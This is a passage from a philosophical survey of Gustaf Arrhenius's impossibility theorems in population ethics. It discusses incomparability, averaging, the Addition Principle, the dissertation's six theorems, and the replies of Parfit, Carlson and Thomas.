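They also point out a practical difficulty, which the populations above can illustrate. Suppose someone can either have A + A' + E now or wait and choose later between A + C and A + B. Waiting looks permissible, because A + C is not worse than A + A' + E. But A + C and A + B are not ranked against each other, so choosing A + B later looks permissible too. The person then ends up with A + B, which is worse than the A + A' + E they turned down. Remembering the rejected option would prevent this, and in some cases so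 would using the same level in the range for both choices.

A more promising source of incomparability is the make-up of welfare itself. Thornley (2022), in *Critical Levels, Critical Ranges, and Imprecise Exchange Rates in Population Axiology*, observes that there is often no precise truth about whether some bad is worth undergoing for some good. If the exchange rates between goods and bads are imprecise, some combinations of them will be incomparable with others. This can explain why two lives, or two populations of the same size, are sometimes incomparable, which a critical range can't do by itself. Arrhenius asked for this kind of reason, but its defenders still have to show that the imprecision affects the particular comparisons in the proof.

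Incomparability has a further cost when outcomes are uncertain. *Share the Sugar* (2024) argues that it conflicts with two principles about lotteries:

- One lottery can be better than another only if some possible outcome of the first is better than some possible outcome of the second.
- If one lottery gives some people unambiguously better prospects and everyone else equally good ones, it is better.

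Anyone who appeals to incomparability would have to give up one of these. Bossert, Cato and Kamaga (2025) nevertheless propose a class of incomplete rankings in *Population ethics with thresholds*. These rankings compare the critical-level values of two populations using a threshold, which may depend on how much the populations differ in size.

### Averages

The proof uses averages twice, both times to apply the requirement about equality. D has a higher average than A + C only if the gains in moving from A + C to D outweigh the losses. Ten people lose 96 each, a total of 960, and 1,505 people gain 1 each, a total of 1,505. We must therefore be able to compare the size of a fall from 100 to 4 with the size of a rise from 3 to 4.

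The theorem needs an interval scale because an ordering of lives from worse to better doesn't settle how averages compare. If the numbers represented only the order, we could just as well write 1,000 for very high welfare. The average of A + C would then be about 9.6, above D's 4, although nobody's place in the order would have changed.

Griffin's doubts about measuring welfare would undermine this step, because the requirement about equality wouldn't apply where averages make no sense. Arrhenius answers with the 1999 theorem, which does not use averages. So the assumption limits this proof, but dropping it doesn't avoid the wider problem.

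### The Addition Principle

The Addition Principle is easy to overlook because it appears only once, at the end of the first half. Arrhenius's main argument for it is that all existing theories imply it. This is weaker support than the other requirements have, because someone who hopes to avoid the theorem's conclusion is looking for a new theory.

An egalitarian could also have reason to reject it. Adding six badly off people to ten very happy ones creates a small, sharply divided population, whereas adding 1,505 results in a population with almost everyone at the same level, which is less unequal by some measures.

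For instance, we violate the Addition Principle if we value a population by multiplying its total welfare by one minus its Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone is equal. A then has a value of 1,000. Adding the six people at 4 lowers this to about 664, but adding the 1,505 people at 3 raises it to about 4,551.

This axiology does not solve the paradox, because it agrees with the total view about perfectly equal populations and so implies the Repugnant Conclusion. But it shows that an axiology can violate the principle for a recognisable reason. Of the six requirements, this principle most needs a better defence or a replacement.

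### Values other than welfare

Some people will object that welfare isn't all that matters. If liberty matters too, and nothing determines how much welfare a given amount of liberty is worth, then a population with more welfare and less liberty than another may be incomparable with it. Even if all values can be weighed against one another, values other than welfare could still conflict with a particular requirement. For example, someone who cares about desert might reject the Dominance Principle because they think raising everyone's welfare makes things worse if everyone is a wrongdoer.

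Arrhenius answers that we can stipulate that the populations in the proof are equally free and equally deserving, and differ only in size and welfare. If the six requirements hold at least in such cases, the contradiction follows for a pluralist as well. To escape it, a pluralist would have to reject one of the requirements even where only welfare is at stake, and the other values couldn't justify doing that.

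This works well for liberty and desert, but some values are harder to hold constant because they concern what makes lives go well. In his later work Parfit argued that populations can be only imprecisely comparable. He first traced this to differences in population size, which could not affect the comparisons between populations of the same size. Partly because of Arrhenius's criticism, he later traced it instead to a conflict between the quality of the best things in life and the quantity of welfare. On this view, D might not be at least as good as A + C, because ten people in A + C have art, science and deep friendships, and perhaps nobody in D does.

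In *Population Ethics and Conflict-of-Value Imprecision* (2022), Arrhenius replies that a life can have very low welfare and still contain the best things. Someone might have sixty splendid years followed by twenty years of horrible suffering, and the life as a whole would be barely worth living. Parfit called a population of such lives "Roller-Coaster Z", and a population of dull lives without much good or bad "Drab Z". Arrhenius argues that a drab population is surely better than a roller-coaster one if everyone in it is slightly better off, so if Parfit's view can't block the Repugnant Conclusion for roller-coaster populations, it can't block it for drab ones either.

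The same reasoning applies to the proof. In a roller-coaster version of D, all 1,515 people have welfare 3.9. This population is perfectly equal, its average is still above 3.64, and it doesn't lack the best things in life, so Parfit's conflict gives no reason to deny that it is at least as good as A + C. A drab D at 4 is better still, by the Dominance Principle. Parfit's defenders could answer that horrible suffering also makes populations imprecisely comparable, even when the people who suffer have lives worth living overall. They would then have to explain why no number of people lifted from 3 to 3.9 could settle the comparison.

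## The dissertation's six theorems

The theorem of the 2000 paper depends on completeness, on comparisons of average welfare, and on the Addition Principle. In the 1999 paper, Arrhenius proved a theorem that requires none of these. The third of the dissertation's six theorems is a slightly stronger version of it. The first four theorems are about which populations are better, and Arrhenius orders them by how plausible he finds their conditions, with the most plausible last. The other two are about which choices are wrong.

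Arrhenius removed the completeness assumption mostly by changing "not worse" to "at least as good". So someone who thinks that two populations are incomparable still has to say which condition fails in order to avoid the contradiction.

The *Quality Condition* replaces the requirement to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion. It requires that some perfectly equal population with very high welfare be at least as good as any population with very low positive welfare. The *Egalitarian Dominance Condition* is the old Dominance Principle, limited to cases where the better-off population is perfectly equal. Arrhenius proves in an appendix to the dissertation that, if all populations are comparable, any theory that meets the Egalitarian Dominance Condition and avoids the Repugnant Conclusion also meets the Quality Condition.

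### Griffin and the problem with averages

Averages were harder to remove. In *Well-Being* (1986), James Griffin suggested that enough of one good can be better than any amount of another, even if each extra unit of the lesser good keeps its full value. For example, fifty years with close relationships, understanding and an appreciation of beauty might be better for someone than any number of years barely worth living. If the same is true across different people's lives, a large population with excellent lives could be better than a population of any size with barely good ones.

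Arrhenius takes Griffin to mean that we can't place all lives on a scale that lets us add or average their welfare, and that we have to rank some lives directly, as we might rank a few Rembrandts against the rest of the Dutch school. Arrhenius accepts this as a legitimate way to avoid the earlier paradoxes, including his own theorem in the 2000 paper, which compares averages.

His answer is the *Inequality Aversion Condition*. For any three welfare levels and any number of people at the highest, there is some larger number of people at the lowest such that a population of the same total size with everyone at the middle level would be at least as good as the two groups combined.

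This condition compares welfare levels only as "higher" or "lower". Under one rule that satisfies it, if the worst off are at least 99.99 percent of the population, it is better for everyone to be at the same level, as long as that level is higher than that of the worst off. On this rule, 100,000 people at level 2 are better than 10 at level 100 and 99,990 at level 1, and this would still be true if the 10 were at level 1,000 or a million.

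The obvious objection is that the gains could be tiny. If the two lower levels differ only by one mild pinprick on a person's fifth birthday, it is hard to believe that sparing enough people the pinprick could make up for the loss of ten excellent lives. Arrhenius replies that lives can improve significantly and still have very low welfare. If a disease kills children before the age of ten, a medicine that gives them two more years leaves their lifetime welfare very low, but enough gains of that size could surely outweigh a few large losses. The proofs need only a few very low levels, so we can choose ones that differ by this much without settling the pinprick case.

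He also derives the condition from the *Non-Elitism Condition*, which requires that a slight loss for one of the best off can always be outweighed by raising some number of the worst off to that person's new level, whoever else exists at levels in between. The Non-Elitism Condition doesn't involve weighing small gains against large losses.

For example, suppose ten people are at 100 and a vast number are at 1, and that raising one person is enough to make up for each slight loss. The ten drop to 99 one at a time, and with each drop one other person rises from 1 to 99, leaving 20 people at 99. The next round leaves 40 people at 98, and after 98 rounds everyone is at 2 if the population has about 3 × 10³⁰ members. No single step looks objectionable, since one person loses a little and another gains a lot.

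### The first two theorems

The first theorem uses a similar descent, but with populations that grow. The *Quantity Condition* requires that, for any number of people at a positive level, some larger number at a slightly lower level is at least as good. Suppose that doubling the population is always enough. Then 20 people at 99 are at least as good as ten at 100, and 40 at 98 are at least as good as those 20. After 99 steps we reach about 6 × 10³⁰ people at 1. The same number of people at 3 would be better still, by Egalitarian Dominance, and therefore better than the original ten at 100. The same argument works for a starting population of any size at 100, which contradicts the Quality Condition.

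Arrhenius doesn't put much weight on this theorem, because the Quantity Condition is disputable. The average view rejects it at the first step. Teruji Thomas raises a more general worry in *Topics in population ethics* (2016), arguing that some of the impossibility theorems have little more force than sorites arguments, which remove grains from a heap one by one and conclude that a single grain is still a heap. A chain of 99 small steps is clearly open to this objection.

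The second theorem is a version of the Mere Addition Paradox and needs no such chain. It replaces the Mere Addition Principle with the *Dominance Addition Condition*, which requires that a population doesn't become worse when everyone in it becomes better off and people with positive welfare join them. This condition is harder to reject, though critical-level utilitarianism violates it. The other conditions are Quality, Inequality Aversion and Egalitarian Dominance.

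Suppose that ten people at welfare level 100 satisfy the Quality Condition, and that Inequality Aversion gives the number 1,000 for ten people at level 101 and the low levels 2 and 1. The welfare numbers indicate only order.

| Population | Members |
|---|---|
| A | 10 people at 100 |
| Mixed | 10 people at 101 and 1,000 at 1 |
| C | 1,010 people at 2 |
| B | 1,010 people at 3 |

1. A is at least as good as B, by the Quality Condition.
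2. B is better than C, by Egalitarian Dominance.
3. C is at least as good as Mixed, by Inequality Aversion.
4. So A is better than Mixed, by transitivity.
5. But Mixed is not worse than A, by Dominance Addition, because the original ten have all gained and the other 1,000 have lives worth living.

The last two lines, "A is better than Mixed" and "Mixed is not worse than A", contradict each other directly, so the proof doesn't need completeness.

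### The circle without the Addition Principle

The third theorem also drops Dominance Addition and uses the circle from the 2000 proof. Arrhenius replaces the first half of that proof, including the Addition Principle, with a single application of the *Weak Quality Addition Condition*. This condition requires that, for any population X, there is some perfectly equal group with very high welfare whose addition to X is at least as good as adding any group with very low positive welfare.

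The 1999 paper used a stronger condition, which requires the same excellent group to be good enough whatever the existing population is like. The average view fails that condition but meets the new one. If 1,000 people already exist at welfare level −100, the average view ranks adding ten people at 100 below adding a million people at 3, but it ranks adding 2,000 people at 100 above adding any number at 3.

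The table shows the circle as it now stands, using groups like those in the 2000 proof. Each population is at least as good as the next, and the last is better than the first. The right-hand column gives the Arrhenius paper's example of a theory that violates each condition, and what that theory implies about these populations.

| Link | Condition | Theory that violates it |
|---|---|---|
| 1,515 at 2, then 15 at 100 with 1,500 at 1 | Inequality Aversion | Maximax, which looks only at the best off (2 against 100) |
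| 15 at 100 with 1,500 at 1, then 15 at 100 with one at −1 | Non-Sadism | Critical-level utilitarianism with a level of 10 (−12,150 against 1,339) |
| 15 at 100 with one at −1, then 10 at 100 with 6 at 3 | Non-Extreme Priority | Maximin (−1 against 3) |
| 10 at 100 with 6 at 3, then 1,515 at 3 | Weak Quality Addition | Total view (1,018 against 4,545) |
| 1,515 at 3, then back to 1,515 at 2 | Egalitarian Dominance | Complete indifference, which ranks all populations as equally good |

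*Non-Sadism* is the earlier requirement to avoid the Sadistic Conclusion, restated in terms of "at least as good". *Non-Extreme Priority* is essentially the Minimal Non-Extreme Priority Principle.

This is a clear improvement on the 2000 theorem, but Weak Quality Addition not only excludes the Repugnant Conclusion but also extends the judgment behind that exclusion to additions to every possible population. In the proof, the existing population is just six people at 3, whose existence gives someone who rejects the Repugnant Conclusion little reason to change their mind.

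### The fourth theorem

Some philosophers, including Erik Carlson, reject Non-Sadism where the added unhappiness is slight, and the fourth theorem allows for this. Its *Weak Non-Sadism Condition* requires only that, for some number of people at some negative welfare level, adding them is never better than adding people with positive welfare. The negative level can be as terrible as we like.

In exchange, two other conditions become stronger. Non-Elitism replaces Inequality Aversion, and the *General Non-Extreme Priority Condition* replaces the earlier priority condition. The general condition requires that a slight loss to a person at any welfare level can be outweighed if enough other people have very high rather than very low positive welfare. Egalitarian Dominance and Weak Quality Addition stay the same.

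Arrhenius thinks this theorem is the strongest because he finds its conditions the most compelling, not because it assumes less at every point. If we apply the general priority condition repeatedly, enough excellent lives can make up for any number of terrible ones when the alternative is that everyone has a life barely worth living. Some will dislike this consequence, but Arrhenius isn't sure that it is counterintuitive. He quotes Alastair Norcross's observation that a national speed limit of 50 miles per hour in the United States would probably save many lives each year, and that it is far from obvious that we are wrong to forgo one for convenience.

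### When every choice is wrong

All four theorems assume that "at least as good as" is transitive, and some philosophers would rather give up this assumption than any of the conditions. Others, such as David Boonin-Vail, hoped that the paradox could be solved for choices even if it couldn't be solved for the goodness of outcomes. Arrhenius addresses both groups with the last two theorems.

One can't simply rewrite the earlier proofs in terms of what is permissible, because permissibility isn't transitive in the same way. In an example Arrhenius borrows from Parfit, a woman can have a child with a mild disability or no child, and both seem permissible. Both might also be permissible if her options were no child or the same child without the disability. But if she has all three options, it would be wrong to have the child with the disability.

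So Arrhenius considers only what is wrong within a single choice. Apart from Egalitarian Dominance, each condition now has the form "if it is wrong to choose this population, it is also wrong to choose that one". He also assumes *Separate Satisfiability*, Jan Österberg's principle that in any situation, at least one option is not wrong.

For the fifth theorem, suppose that someone has to choose among the four populations of the second proof.

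1. It is wrong to choose C, because B is available and everyone in it is better off.
2. If C is wrong, so is Mixed, by the normative version of Inequality Aversion.
3. If Mixed is wrong, so is A, by the normative version of Dominance Addition.
4. If A is wrong, so is B, by the normative version of the Quality Condition.

Every option is wrong, which contradicts Separate Satisfiability. The proof of the sixth theorem applies the same argument to the five populations of the circle. Choosing the 1,515 people at 2 is wrong because 1,515 at 3 are available. The argument then follows the table from top to bottom until choosing the 1,515 at 3 is wrong too.

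These proofs don't use the transitivity of "better than", so rejecting transitivity doesn't avoid their conclusions. One could avoid them by accepting that there are moral dilemmas in which every option is wrong, but Arrhenius finds it reasonable to require that acting rightly be at least logically possible.

A more promising reply is to reject the conditionals. In Parfit's example, having the child with the disability becomes wrong once a better option for that child exists, but this doesn't make it wrong to have no child. Likewise, C is wrong because B is available, which doesn't obviously count against choosing Mixed. A defender of the theorem could answer that the child with the disability has a personal complaint, whereas B and C may contain entirely different people. But that answer needs an argument, and the conditional versions seem easier to doubt than the originals.

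### Are there finitely many steps?

Several conditions refer to "slightly" higher or lower welfare. To make this exact, Arrhenius assumes *Discreteness*, which says that there are only finitely many welfare levels between any two. "Slightly higher" then means "one level up". He thinks it improbable that differences in welfare between lives can be arbitrarily small. He also argues that it wouldn't matter if they could, since we could choose a series of levels as closely spaced as we like and prove the theorems for lives at those levels.

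In *Reconstructing Arrhenius's Impossibility Theorems*, a note from April 2016, Thomas gives much shorter proofs and shows where the assumption is important. He imagines neighbouring welfare levels that differ by about as much as someone gains from eating a gram of chocolate. Steps this small make the Quantity and Non-Elitism Conditions plausible, but there must also be few enough steps between a terrible life and an excellent one. Thomas notes a slight tension between these demands.

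*On Some Impossibility Theorems in Population Ethics* (Carlson 2015) shows how a theory can use this tension to avoid the impossibility. Suppose a pair of whole numbers represents each life's welfare, the first for higher goods and the second for lower ones. Lives are ranked by the first number, and the second only breaks ties. Every level then has a next one up, but infinitely many levels lie between (0, 1) and (1, 0), and no number of small gains in lower goods adds up to one unit of the higher. This is close to Griffin's view, and to Parfit's claim that a century of ecstasy would be better for him than an eternity of muzak and potatoes.

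To rank populations, we add up the first and second numbers separately and compare the totals in the same order of priority. In the first theorem, the descent from ten people at (1, 0) goes to (1, −1), then (1, −2), and so on. It never reaches (0, 1), so the Quantity Condition doesn't lead to barely good lives. The theory also avoids the Repugnant Conclusion, because ten people at (1, 0) are better than any number of people at (0, 1).

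Carlson's main target is a later result. Arrhenius's later work has six theorems about which populations are better. The first four are essentially those of the dissertation, the fifth dates from 2003 and the sixth from 2009. These six don't include the theorems about wrong choices. *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics* (Arrhenius 2011) presents a version of the later sixth theorem. It reuses the name "Weak Quality Addition" for a less demanding condition, which compares adding the excellent lives with adding some terrible lives and any number of barely good ones. Thomas found a mistake in the proof of that theorem and repaired it by slightly weakening the result. The mistake doesn't affect the theorems of 2000.

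Carlson's escape affects the dissertation's theorems to different degrees. His theory meets all the conditions of the first and fourth theorems, so both fail without Discreteness or something close to it. Arrhenius thought the fourth theorem was the strongest.

The second and third theorems still hold, because Carlson's theory violates Inequality Aversion. In his theory, if ten people fall from (1, 0) to (0, 2), no number of people rising from (0, 1) to (0, 2) can make up for it. Discreteness doesn't appear in the 1999 proof, which needs only three very low welfare levels. But without Discreteness, Non-Elitism no longer implies Inequality Aversion, so Inequality Aversion loses its best support. Carlson finds the condition contestable, and says its name is misleading because the total view satisfies it while giving no weight to equality. Both theorems about wrong choices use the normative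 version of the condition, so the same doubt applies to them.

The theorem of the 2000 paper excludes Carlson's theory by assuming that welfare fits on an ordinary interval scale. If we instead represent welfare by pairs of numbers and average each number separately, his theory meets all six of that paper's requirements. Ten people at (1, 0) together with any number at (0, 3) have a higher average than an equally large population at (0, 4), so the requirement about equality no longer favours the equal population.

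Whether this is a good solution depends on whether welfare could have such a structure. Carlson admits that his two-number theory is simplistic. His more realistic example is a life that contains only mild pleasure. We can always improve it slightly by adding another second of pleasure, but it will never be as good as the best life we can imagine. To make it that good, we have to add something of a new kind, such as friendship or knowledge, and he thinks this can't be an arbitrarily small improvement. Someone who thinks friendship comes in degrees, down to a single pleasant conversation, will doubt this.

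The two-number theory also has unattractive results. For example, one person at (1, 0) and a trillion people at (0, −5) have a total of (1, −5 trillion). Nearly everyone in this world has a life that is bad for them, yet the theory ranks it above an empty world.

Thomas makes a similar criticism in *Some Possibilities in Population Axiology* (2018), which Carlson saw as an unpublished manuscript. In *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Prospect Axiology*, Thornley (2021) accepts that each of Arrhenius's later six theorems depends on the assumption that a finite series of slight differences connects any two welfare levels. He calls this assumption dubious and offers an impossibility result about rankings of risky prospects that doesn't need it.
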